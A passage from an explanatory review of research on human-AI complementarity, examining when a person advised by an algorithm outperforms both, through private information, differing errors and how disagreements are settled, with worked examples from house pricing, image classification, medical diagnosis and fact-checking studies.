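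The paper works out where such reversals happen. Let λ be the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has, and let τ_0, τ_H and τ_M measure how much evidence there is in the starting estimate, in the human's hands and in the machine's. In the examples, τ_0 is 1 and the other two are the numbers of pieces. If λ is below one half, advice helps a person who neglects correlation, however weak the machine is. If λ is above one half, advice helps only when

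τ_M > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

For the expert with nine pieces, the right-hand side is 3.33 and the machine has only 3, so the advice does harm. With enough overlap, complementarity becomes impossible however able the machine is. For a human with three pieces of evidence, this happens once they have 87.5% of what the machine knows.

In the paper's model, better AI does not increase the overlap to the point where people have nothing to add. A machine that draws more evidence at random from the same sources picks up what the human knows and what the human doesn't in constant proportions, and whatever the human knows from outside those sources stays private. The random draw is a convenient assumption, since developers probably look for the most predictive evidence first, and experts probably rely on the same evidence. The paper also notes that the overlap can change when a machine gains access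 to new kinds of data.

### A photograph that only people could see

Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of private information by giving people photographs of houses that they withheld from the machine. The task was to estimate each house's listing price. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of a data set of 15,474 houses with an average price of $703,120. The model had each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

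The researchers recruited 120 people online and randomly assigned half of them to see a photograph of each house's exterior as well as the data. After exclusions, 53 remained in the group without photographs and 48 in the group with them. Each participant valued the same 15 houses. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's prediction with a range showing its uncertainty, and then adjusted that prediction to reach a final answer.

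| Average error, or reduction in error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Team's gain over the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent potential realised | $14,468 | $27,860 |

With the photograph, the team clearly outperformed the AI. Without it, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People with the photograph also used the AI's advice better, rather than dismissing it because they had extra information. They realised 45% of the inherent potential (the gain available from using the human's estimate wherever it was closer than the AI's), compared with 34% for people without the photograph. Both groups lost much of this gain, about $11,500 without the photograph and $12,800 with it, mostly by making final estimates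 that were worse than the AI's. The gain of $15,071 is about 9% of what perfect estimates would have gained.

The photograph improved people's own estimates by about $50,800, but the team's by only about $12,100. Some of that difference is expected. If attractive houses tend to stand on expensive streets, the model's estimate already reflects part of what the photograph shows, so even someone who combined the two perfectly would gain less from the photograph than an unaided person does.

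The photograph gave people evidence that the AI lacked, but it also reduced their disadvantage in accuracy from about $88,200 to $37,400. The accuracy explanation predicts a larger gain when this gap narrows, so the result is not proof that private information makes teams better. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another group whose own estimates improved just as much because of something the AI already knew, such as typical prices per square foot in each city. The experiment also used only 15 houses, so it is much better evidence about how these participants differed than about how much photographs help with houses in general.

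### Using private information in the wrong places

People can have private information without knowing when to use it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. Participants sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers suspected that people would still mix their own forecast and the algorithm's in the same proportions every time, a habit they call naïve advice weighting.

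A forecaster who splits the difference with an algorithm can give it too much weight for one product and too little for another. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. For the first, the forecaster knows about a promotion that the algorithm has no data on and correctly expects 140. For the second, the forecaster has no extra information and guesses 80, when the right answer is 100. Splitting the difference gives 120 and 90 instead of 140 and 100.

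Participants showed this bias, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast. This reduced error by 34%. In the example, a person would estimate how much the promotion adds to 100, without using the second forecast.

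The second experiment is especially good evidence for the information explanation because participants needed to know only what information went into the algorithm, not how it worked. The same knowledge helps people avoid correlation neglect, because someone who knows that the algorithm has already used the shadow on the scan won't count it twice. However, the figures measure how well people used the algorithm, and a large reduction in their error does not by itself mean that they outperformed it.

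Professionals make similar mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. In the framework's terms, the misuse penalty usually exceeded the benefit of assistance.

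### When a private fact gets too much weight

The broken leg is an easy case because the clinician knows exactly how much it matters. Most private evidence is vaguer. A patient seems unusually tired, or a house looks neglected, and the person who notices has to judge how much that should change the answer.

The earlier model gives an idea of how much misjudgment a team can afford. Let the machine have three pieces of evidence and an error of 0.250, and let the human add a fourth piece that only they have. At its proper weight, it reduces the error to 0.200. If the human treats it as k times as informative as it really is, the error becomes

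(4 + k²) / (4 + k)².

When the human's private information gets twice its proper weight, the team's error is 0.222, still lower than the machine's alone. At three times the proper weight, the error is 0.265, which is higher than the machine's alone. The break-even point is about 2.7 times the proper weight. It moves towards 2 as the machine's evidence grows, so a person who gives useful private information twice its proper weight may add nothing to the accuracy of a very well-informed machine.

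People tend to overrate their own information. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attributed people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. But the participants studied by Balakrishnan and colleagues gave their private information too little weight when it was valuable, so overconfidence can't be the whole problem. In either case, private information creates potential for complementarity. Whether the team realises any of it depends on how well people judge the information's worth, which they can't learn from the information alone.

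### Gains when both see the same thing

Another problem for the information explanation is that teams can gain even when neither member has private information. In a second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people and an AI classified the same distorted images, and the teams still made fewer errors than either did alone.

The framework can accommodate this, perhaps too easily. Suppose a scan has six relevant features, and the algorithm picks up three and the doctor the other three. The algorithm passes on only its conclusion. When their answers are combined, the doctor and the algorithm are in the same position as two people with entirely separate evidence, so the first row of the table applies. In the framework's mathematics, a feature the algorithm overlooked is equivalent to one it never received. The framework even counts medical training as part of a physician's information.

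If "information" covers all of this, the information explanation is true of every possible team. The complementarity potential is positive exactly when each member's judgment adds something to the other's, so no experiment could find potential without information. The narrower version, about evidence that only one member has, is testable, and it fits some teams well but is wrong as a claim about all of them. In the house-price experiment, removing the photograph eliminated about four fifths of the gain over the AI, though part of that drop may be due to the wider accuracy gap.

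The two kinds of advantage also call for different remedies. Hemmer and colleagues chose to withhold the photograph from their model, although a model that accepts images could have used it. A hospital can likewise give its algorithm the patient's history, so that both the doctor and the algorithm have it. But if the doctor's advantage comes from reading the same scan differently, more data about the patient won't give the algorithm what it is missing.

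## When human and machine make different errors

A doctor and an algorithm that read scans differently will also misread different scans. According to the error explanation, this is why a team can beat both of its members. "Different errors" can mean different types of error, as when an algorithm raises many false alarms and a doctor misses many cancers. It can also mean low error overlap, as when each misses one cancer in four but they never miss the same one. A pair can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees a gain.

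### Misses against false alarms

In the biopsy example, with the prevalence and the action threshold both at 0.1, expected loss is proportional to the combined error. The doctor's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.75. Machine C+ has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, so it catches most cancers but flags many healthy patients. Machine C− has the reverse, 0.6 and 0.9. Among patients with the same true condition, the doctor's mistakes are independent of the machine's.

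| Who decides | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C+ alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C− alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Doctor and C+, biopsy if both flag | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.425 |
| Doctor and C+, biopsy if either flags | 0.025 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Doctor and C−, biopsy if both flag | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.575 |
| Doctor and C−, biopsy if either flags | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.425 |

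The doctor, C+ and C− are equally good alone, and each machine can form a better team with the doctor, but the two teams need opposite rules. Because the threshold equals the prevalence, a biopsy is worthwhile when the two answers together raise the odds of cancer above their starting point. The doctor's flag multiplies the odds by 3, and the doctor's all-clear divides them by 3. A flag from C+ multiplies the odds by 2.25 and its all-clear divides them by 6, so the odds fall whenever the doctor and C+ disagree, and a biopsy is worthwhile only if both flag. A flag from C− multiplies the odds by 6 and its all-clear divides them by 2.25, so the odds rise whenever the doctor and C− disagree, and a flag from either is enough.

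In each pair, the two rules' errors add up to 1, as do the two members' errors. The wrong rule therefore adds exactly as much error as the right one removes, which matters if a supervisor learns the wrong rule for C−.

C+ and C− could be the same algorithm with different cut-offs. Many algorithms compute a score and flag every patient above a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in sick and healthy patients, one algorithm can behave as either C+ or C−. A cut-off halfway between theirs would give it a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.78 and a combined error of 0.44, the lowest it can reach alone. But at that setting the doctor's yes-or-no answer adds nothing, because whenever the two disagree it is better to follow the algorithm. With the cut-off of C+ or C−, the algorithm is worse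 alone but the team reaches 0.425, so a hospital that chose the cut-off by testing the algorithm alone would get a slightly worse team. If the doctor saw the score itself instead of a yes or no, the ideal team would reach about 0.34.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this kind of tuning on Stall Catchers, a citizen-science project in which volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Volunteers completed 150 trials, first alone and then with recommendations from three simulated algorithms, which were equally accurate but had different rates of misses and false alarms.

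The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. An algorithm that missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms suited them, because they could easily reject the false alarms. This is how a team should use C+. Tuning the algorithm this way mattered most for volunteers who were about as accurate as it was. Novices improved with any help but stayed below the algorithm's accuracy, so an algorithm whose errors suited them did not make up for a large accuracy gap.

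### Wrong about different patients

The C+ example assumed independent mistakes. Changing only the overlap, with the doctor and C+ as accurate as before, changes the result.

Suppose C+ looks at the same shadows as the doctor but suspects cancer more readily, so it flags everyone the doctor flags and others too. The error types are as different as before, but requiring both flags reproduces the doctor's decisions and accepting either flag reproduces the machine's. The combined error stays at 0.50, and the complementarity potential is zero. If the doctor and C+ are never wrong about the same patient, requiring both flags lowers the combined error to 0.35. The gain therefore grows as the overlap shrinks, which the error explanation requires. It is zero with complete overlap, 0.075 with independent errors, and 0.15 with no overlap.

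Low overlap in errors can still be useless if the human and machine make the same types of error. Suppose the machine has the same sensitivity and specificity as the doctor, 0.75, and the two are again never wrong about the same patient. Whenever they agree, they are right. But they disagree about half of all patients, and among those the chance of cancer is still 10%, exactly the action threshold. No rule that uses only the two answers can get the combined error below 0.50. At any other threshold the team would gain, because the right response to a disagreement would be clear.

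The combined error also depends on which errors overlap. When a biopsy requires both flags, a cancer that both members miss does no more harm than one that only one of them misses, and a false alarm does harm only if both raise it. If the doctor shares all of C+'s misses and none of its false alarms, the combined error falls to 0.25, which is lower than with no overlap. A single correlation between the two members' errors does not distinguish shared misses from shared false alarms.

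### Using confidence to settle disagreements

Yes-or-no answers leave out how sure each member is. If the member who is wrong tends to be less sure, a team can use the low overlap in errors even when the answers alone don't show who is right. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this for image classification.

In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label. The correct label's score is higher on average, and the judge's ability, a, is the size of that advantage relative to the random noise. The noise in two judges' scores for the same label has a correlation ρ, which is high if the same images tend to mislead both. A machine reports its scores as probabilities, while a person reports one label with low, medium or high confidence, from which the model infers the person's hidden scores. After fitting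 the model to images with known answers, the researchers used it to find the most probable label for new ones.

If the noise has the same size for both judges, their formula for an ideal combination makes the pair as accurate as one judge with ability A, where

A² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²).

This can be rearranged as

A² = a_M² + (a_H − ρ·a_M)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is never negative, so an ideal combination is never worse than the machine or, by symmetry, the human. If the machine is the better member, the pair beats it at every correlation below 1 unless a_H equals ρ·a_M. For two judges who are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the best combined accuracy is 83% when ρ is 0, 79% when ρ is 0.4 and 76% when ρ is 0.8.

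Steyvers and colleagues used a different standard of complementarity, though, asking whether a person and a machine together beat both two people and two machines. In their study, 145 people and several versions of five neural networks sorted 1,200 images at four levels of distortion into 16 categories. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Mixed pairs beat both other kinds of pair only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, partly because adding a second good machine can help more than adding a much less accurate person.

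A statistical model with access to past answers combined the judgments of each human-machine pair. On the most distorted images, the pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both judges' confidence and 67.4% when it used neither. A person who has to weigh their own "medium" confidence against a machine's 80% may do much worse.

### Is there a correlation that rules out a gain?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make a stronger claim. (They are a different group from the Guo and colleagues who proposed the ideal decision-maker benchmark.) They consider every rule that combines the human's and the machine's answers and confidence levels, and measure overlap in errors as the correlation between the human being wrong and the machine being wrong. Their theorem is supposed to show that a team can beat its better member only if this correlation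 is below a threshold, ρ*.

For two members with the same accuracy a, their formula reduces to

ρ* = a² / (1 − a).

At a = 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. The paper notes that the formula is exact only near chance. Above about 62% accuracy, it gives a threshold greater than 1, which no correlation can reach, and at 75% the threshold is 2.25. Yet the paper concludes that two radiologists with 75% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.80 probably cannot improve by combining their answers. That conclusion seems to use the approximation ρ* ≈ a, which holds only near chance.

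The impossibility claim also fails in a simple case. Two radiologists read 100 scans. Both misread the same 24, and each misreads one more that the other gets right, so the correlation between their errors is 0.95. If the one who is right is also more confident on each of the two scans they disagree about, following the more confident radiologist gives 76 right answers, compared with 75 for either alone. The model of Steyvers and colleagues likewise allows a gain for equally able judges at any correlation below 1. For the paper's two radiologists, the gain would be about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to justify paying a second radiologist.

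Another of the paper's formulas gives a best team accuracy of about 96% for two judges who are each 75% accurate and make independent errors. That is higher than the 94% a team would reach by picking the right answer every time at least one judge had it.

If the members differ in ability and the team can only choose between their two answers, Steyvers and colleagues' model allows a gain only when ρ is below a threshold, the weaker member's ability divided by the stronger member's. Above that threshold, the team never has good reason to follow the weaker member when the two disagree. The threshold depends on the gap between the members' abilities rather than their general level of accuracy, so it connects the error explanation to the accuracy explanation.

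The paper's data are more useful than its theorem. It analyses 4,000 human-AI pairs built from Steyvers and colleagues' images. The 2,153 pairs below its threshold for error overlap gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that gains shrink as errors overlap more, but the near-zero average doesn't rule out gains for some pairs above the threshold.

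### A guarantee when the AI's quality is unknown

These calculations assume that someone knows how good the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* drops this assumption. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments and compare its predictions with their own, but they have to run the experiments to find out whether the model is right.

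In the paper's main model, θ is the true value, H is the human's forecast and M is the AI's. All three vary around zero, and H is already scaled to be the best forecast the human can make alone. The scientist knows how H relates to θ and how M relates to H, but knows only that the covariance between M and θ is at least some positive number δ. The team's forecast is H + bM, and the question is whether some b reduces the squared error in every situation the scientist considers possible.

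If the human's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a b always exists. If the correlation is positive, the paper gives an exact condition, which under its assumptions simplifies to

Cov(H, M) < δ.

The scientist must be sure that the AI's predictions covary more with the truth than with the scientist's own predictions. The guaranteed reduction in squared error is then (δ − Cov(H, M))² / Var(M).

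Suppose θ and M both have a variance of 1, the human's squared error is 0.50, and δ is 0.5. If the covariance between the two forecasts is 0.3, a weight of b = 0.2 guarantees an error of at most 0.46. If the covariance is 0.6, no positive weight is guaranteed to reduce the error, even though the AI's forecast may still contain useful information. Without this uncertainty, almost any new information in M would help, as in Steyvers and colleagues' model.

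The team is guaranteed to beat only the human, not the AI. If the AI's covariance with the truth were in fact 0.85, the AI alone would have an error of 0.30 and the cautious team 0.32, so the team would show human augmentation but not complementarity. The guarantee also depends on the scientist knowing how accurate their own forecasts are, and overconfident people usually don't. The assumption of normally distributed errors matters less, since the paper proves a similar result without it.

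The researchers compared human and model forecasts in two data sets to see whether real errors meet the condition. One was ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions about future events. The correlation between the humans' errors and GPT-5's was 0.96, and adding the model's forecasts brought no visible improvement.

That figure is hard to interpret. Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives a mean squared error of 0.25, far better than the human forecasts (0.514) or the model's (0.451). When the researchers told the model to go against typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216. One possible reason is that many outcomes were reversed in the data. Forecast errors can also be highly correlated even when forecasters work independently. If two forecasters each give a 30% chance of rain, both are off by 70 points when it rains and by 30 when it doesn't.

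The other data set has more believable numbers. It contains forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, where the error correlation between people and GPT-5-mini was 0.22. After rescaling, the human forecasts had a squared error of 0.00524, and adding the model's forecasts reduced it to 0.00510. The contrarian instruction made the model's own forecasts worse, but it lowered the correlation to −0.34 and the combined error to 0.00490, so the less accurate adviser was slightly more useful. None of the other 11 combinations of instructions and data sets produced a negative correlation.

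A measured overlap also may not carry over to new questions. The researchers fitted a combination of human and model forecasts on some topics and tested it on others. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its error was about six times that of a combination fitted on that topic. For several other topics, the errors differed little or not at all.

### Training a machine on what people find hard

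Training might change the overlap between human and machine errors even if prompting rarely does. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) proposed training a model for the team's performance instead of its own. In the proposed system, the machine processes each case first and decides whether to pay for a human opinion. The usual method trains the most accurate model possible and then works out when to ask a person. Wilder and colleagues used records of human answers to train the model and the rule for when to ask together. When the system is likely to ask a person about a case, the model's own answer counts for little in training, which can then focus on the cases the model will handle alone.

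Researchers tested joint training on galaxy photographs and on 127 images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. In the lymph-node images, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within a group containing just 10% of the cases. A conventionally trained model got 29% of that group wrong. The jointly trained model got none of it wrong, but made more mistakes where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training reduced total loss, which includes a penalty for asking the pathologist, by only 2%.

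On the galaxies, joint training cut the loss of the simplest models by 39% on average and that of larger ones by about 9%. A model that can learn nearly everything gains less from specializing, so the benefit may be smaller still with today's models. On the lymph-node images, joint training helped more when a miss counted twice as much as a false alarm.

In the image experiment mentioned earlier, Hemmer and colleagues used a similar idea to test whether people benefit from a machine with different errors. The distorted pictures came from Steyvers and colleagues' collection. One neural network, the baseline AI, learned only from the correct labels. The complementary AI also received a human answer for each training image, which encouraged it to correctly label the images that people find hard.

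The complementary AI had a higher error rate on the full test set, 33.75% against 26.66% for the baseline. To remove this difference, the researchers chose 15 test images on which both AIs had an error rate of 26.66%. They randomly assigned online participants to one AI or the other. After exclusions, 76 worked with the baseline AI and 68 with the complementary one. Participants first classified each image alone, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer.

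| Share of answers | Baseline AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone wrong | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI alone wrong | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Both wrong | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Only the human right | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Team wrong | 24.7% | 14.6% |

Both teams outperformed each of their members, but the gain over the AI alone was 1.9 percentage points with the baseline AI and 12.1 with the complementary one. The correlation between human and AI errors works out to about 0.6 for the baseline pairs and −0.3 for the complementary pairs. Guo and colleagues calculate that, for tasks with 16 categories, a team can gain only if this correlation is below about 0.19, yet the baseline team gained at about three times that level. Their theorem covers only rules that combine answers and confidence, but these participants could also look at the image again.

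This is the best evidence so far that error overlap matters in its own right, because the accuracy gap barely changed and nobody had private information about the images. Lower overlap also made the participants' task easier. By the ratio given earlier, overruling the baseline AI improved accuracy only if people's rate of overruling it when only they were right was more than 1.5 times their rate when only the AI was right. With the complementary AI, the threshold was 1.1 times.

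The participants also realised more of the inherent potential with the complementary AI (89%) than with the baseline AI (58%). A likely reason is that the complementary AI made its mistakes on images that people found easy, so they could reject a wrong answer such as "oven" for a picture of a dog. The experiment therefore changed both how much the errors overlapped and how easy the AI's errors were to spot, and its result can't separate the two effects. It also used only 15 images, chosen so that the complementary AI's lower overall accuracy did not count against it. A hospital that trained its algorithm this way would have to accept that lower accuracy.

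### Cause or symptom?

Hemmer and colleagues hold that humans and machines make different errors because they have different information and process it differently. If so, the error explanation describes the same advantage as the information explanation, but at a later stage, after both have answered.

Much of this seems right. When C+ differed from the doctor only in flagging cases more readily, the two made very different types of error, but neither could improve the other's decisions. C+ was useful only when its mistakes did not simply follow the doctor's, which usually happens because the two respond to different features of the case. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Inkpen and colleagues discuss, supports this. People and an AI of similar accuracy made largely the same mistakes, so telling people how confident the AI was did little to improve their decisions.

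Overlap in errors can still be the right thing to measure and change. Neither Wilder and colleagues nor Hemmer and colleagues needed to know what people overlook in a lymph node or a distorted photograph, because records of people's answers were enough to train a machine that made different errors. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the change in processing came first, but it helped the team by changing which images the machine got wrong.

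Errors can also differ simply because one party is careless. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor copies its answers but accidentally reverses one in ten. The doctor corrects 10 of the algorithm's mistakes and spoils 90 of its right answers. The 10 corrections count as inherent potential, but no one can use them because no one can tell them apart from the 90 new errors. The correlation between the doctor's errors and the algorithm's is about 0.6, the same as for the baseline pairs in the image experiment, although those pairs did gain.

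## Who is followed when human and machine disagree

Different information and different errors produce disagreements in which one member is right, but the team gains only if it follows that member often enough. People were far better at this with the complementary AI in the image experiment than with the photographs in the house-price experiment.

### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner and colleagues sort past yes-or-no decisions by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. Three digits label each pattern, in the order human, AI, final, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the human was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. The counts below come from the knee MRI data, where radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI system's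 answer and then made a final decision.

| Pattern | What happened | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, radiologist kept the answer | 947 |
| 000 | Both wrong, radiologist kept the answer | 82 |
| 101 | Only the radiologist right, kept own answer | 202 |
| 100 | Only the radiologist right, switched to the AI's answer | 21 |
| 011 | Only the AI right, radiologist switched to its answer | 46 |
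| 010 | Only the AI right, radiologist kept own answer | 238 |
| 110 | Both right, radiologist changed to a wrong answer | 11 |
| 001 | Both wrong, radiologist changed to the right answer | 1 |

Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not. This condition is n(101) > n(010), where n is the number of cases in a pattern. Algorithmic correction means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not, or n(011) > n(100).

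Suppose a team always keeps an answer that both members share. According to the paper's main theorem, it achieves complementarity exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. Counting is enough to prove this. The team does better than the AI in patterns 101 and 001, does worse in 010 and 110, and gets the same result in the other four. So the number of right answers the team gains over the AI is

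[n(101) − n(010)] + [n(001) − n(110)].

The same comparison with the human gives

[n(011) − n(100)] + [n(001) − n(110)].

A team that keeps the answers its members share never produces 001 or 110, so the last bracket in each line is zero. The first line is then positive exactly when human correction holds, and the second exactly when algorithmic correction holds. If the AI is the better member, human correction alone is enough for the team to outperform both, because a team that beats the AI also beats the human.

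The theorem only counts right and wrong decisions, so it can't explain why a team follows the right member. But it does show that someone who accepts most good advice and rejects most bad advice, which Campagner and colleagues call appropriate reliance, can still do worse than if they had always followed the advice. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree about 100 patients, and the algorithm is right about 70 of them. The doctor accepts its answer for 40 of those 70 and rejects it for 20 of the other 30. The doctor ends up right about 60 patients, but would have been right about 70 by copying the algorithm.

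### Seven clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven sets of clinical data. Three of the sets come from a study in which 274 medical professionals judged endoscopy videos for bleeding, small-bowel lesions or ulcerative colitis. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal data and simulated in the rest. The last two columns below, calculated from the counts, show the share of disagreements in which clinicians kept their own answer.

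| Data set | Human | AI | Team | Kept own answer when only they were right | Kept own answer when only the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
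| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

The last three data sets show complementarity. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, but human correction held only in those three.

The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were very good at telling when to switch, and gained more right answers this way than they lost by abandoning right answers they shared with the AI. But the study used only 12 images, so a few easily recognisable AI errors could account for much of the result. In the colitis data, 37 of the 70 right answers that the team gained over the clinicians alone came from changes to shared answers, which the simple version of the theorem leaves out.

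Campagner and colleagues conclude that the handling of disagreements matters more than how accurate each member is alone. Their data fit the accuracy explanation just as well, since complementarity appeared in exactly the three data sets where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. The two explanations are compatible, because clinicians kept their own answer in most disagreements in six of the seven data sets, and that habit leads to fewer errors when they are usually the ones who are right. The small-bowel data come closest to an exception, since the AI was three points more accurate than the clinicians, but the team made only 21 fewer correct judgments than the AI out of 4,480.

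### Did the AI silence the radiologists?

In the knee MRI data, at least one team member was right in about 95% of the 1,548 judgments, but the team was right in only 77%. The radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times, and the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of those cases. They were right in 202 of the 440, so they were wrong more often than right when they overrode the AI. Altogether they settled 248 of the 507 disagreements correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would have on average. Always following the AI would have settled 284 correctly.

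By the ratio given earlier, the radiologists had to keep their own answer more than 1.27 times as often when only they were right as when only the AI was right, but they kept it 1.08 times as often.

Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four data sets without complementarity show a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent complementarity by eroding the corrections that people would otherwise make. If so, we would expect clinicians to abandon right answers for the AI's wrong ones, but the counts mostly show something else. The radiologists did this 21 times and rejected the AI's right answer 238 times. Even if they had kept all 21 right answers, the team would have been less accurate than the AI. The same is true of the ECG and bleeding data.

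Comparing the data sets makes the trap look even less likely. In the four without complementarity, clinicians gave up between 9% and 15% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. In the three with complementarity, they gave up 10%, 22% and 36%. The more successful teams were generally no better at keeping their right answers, but two of them were far more willing to drop their wrong ones.

The radiologists also recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer to the case, so the AI could not have influenced that first diagnosis directly. It might still have made them less careful over a long session, but detecting that would require a comparison group that never saw the AI. A weaker version of the trap is real, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, but that reduction comes from the AI's accuracy and not from worse human judgment.

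### When the AI answers first

If a strong AI suppressed human judgment, showing its answer at the start should be especially harmful. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) tested this in the MRI and ECG experiments, first reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*. They had 12 radiologists assess 240 knee scans, half of them with the AI's answer visible from the start. They randomly assigned 44 ECG readers to answer either before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

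Accuracy was higher in both experiments when the AI's answer came first. The difference was largest for the ECGs, where readers who saw the AI's diagnosis first were right 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for those who answered first. The AI was right 70% of the time. Without its help, novices were right 45% of the time and experts 66%, although the researchers measured this only in the group that answered first. One explanation they offer is that people become attached to an answer once they have given it. That would fit the radiologists' 238 rejections of good advice. It also counts against the 2026 paper's suggestion to make people answer first so that they stay engaged.

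When the radiologists answered first and then saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, the result was closer to a dominance trap. They became more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Their accuracy was 73% to 80% with the heat map, depending on expertise, and 84% to 85% without it. So persuasive advice can make people less likely to correct an AI's errors, but here the explanation made the advice persuasive, and the AI was no more accurate than before.

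These figures also show that the radiologists outperformed the AI in some conditions. The 2023 paper reports complementarity for the MRI experiment, but the 2026 analysis does not. The 2026 analysis includes 1,548 judgments, more than the 1,440 that 12 radiologists would make on 120 scans each, so the two papers apparently do not count the same judgments. The knee MRI data are therefore a good illustration of how disagreements can go wrong, but weak evidence that this team had to fail.

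### How endoscopists knew when to switch

The colorectal data come from Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They asked 21 endoscopists to identify adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, among 504 lesions shown in colonoscopy videos. The endoscopists assessed the lesions first without an AI diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with one.

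The endoscopists followed the AI more when it was right. Its advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 for lesions it diagnosed correctly and divided them by 1.85 for lesions it got wrong. They seem to have done this by judging how reliable each answer was. The AI's diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, and the endoscopists took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. When they had disagreed with the AI in the first session, they switched to its diagnosis in 89% of cases if they thought it very confident, but in only 28% if they thought its confidence very low. This was sensible, because the AI was right 91% of the time when it seemed very confident and 67% when it seemed least confident. The endoscopists' own confidence also predicted their accuracy, but had a smaller effect on whether they switched.

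The team's lead over the AI may have a simpler source, though. In about 1,500 of the 10,584 judgments, the endoscopists saw no clear diagnosis from the AI, and the 73% accuracy figure counts these as AI errors. When they did see a clear diagnosis, the AI was right 85% of the time. Overall, the team gave 775 more right answers than the AI. If the endoscopists were right in more than 52% of the unclear cases, which seems likely, then the AI was more accurate than the team on the rest. Much of the gain might then come from people answering where the AI gave no clear diagnosis, and little from settling disagreements well.

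The two-week gap also complicates the counts, because an endoscopist who diagnoses the same video twice will sometimes give different answers for no particular reason. Under the reliance patterns, every such change counts as an effect of the AI's advice.

### Fact-checkers who overruled a confident AI

If people contribute most where the AI is unsure, dividing the cases between people and the AI could work better than having them decide every case together. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with online fact-checkers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; latest version August 2026).

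Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a probability from GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated, and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability. They earned a bonus for being right. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers used these answers to work out how accurate people were at every level of AI confidence, then predicted which division of labour would do best. In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements.

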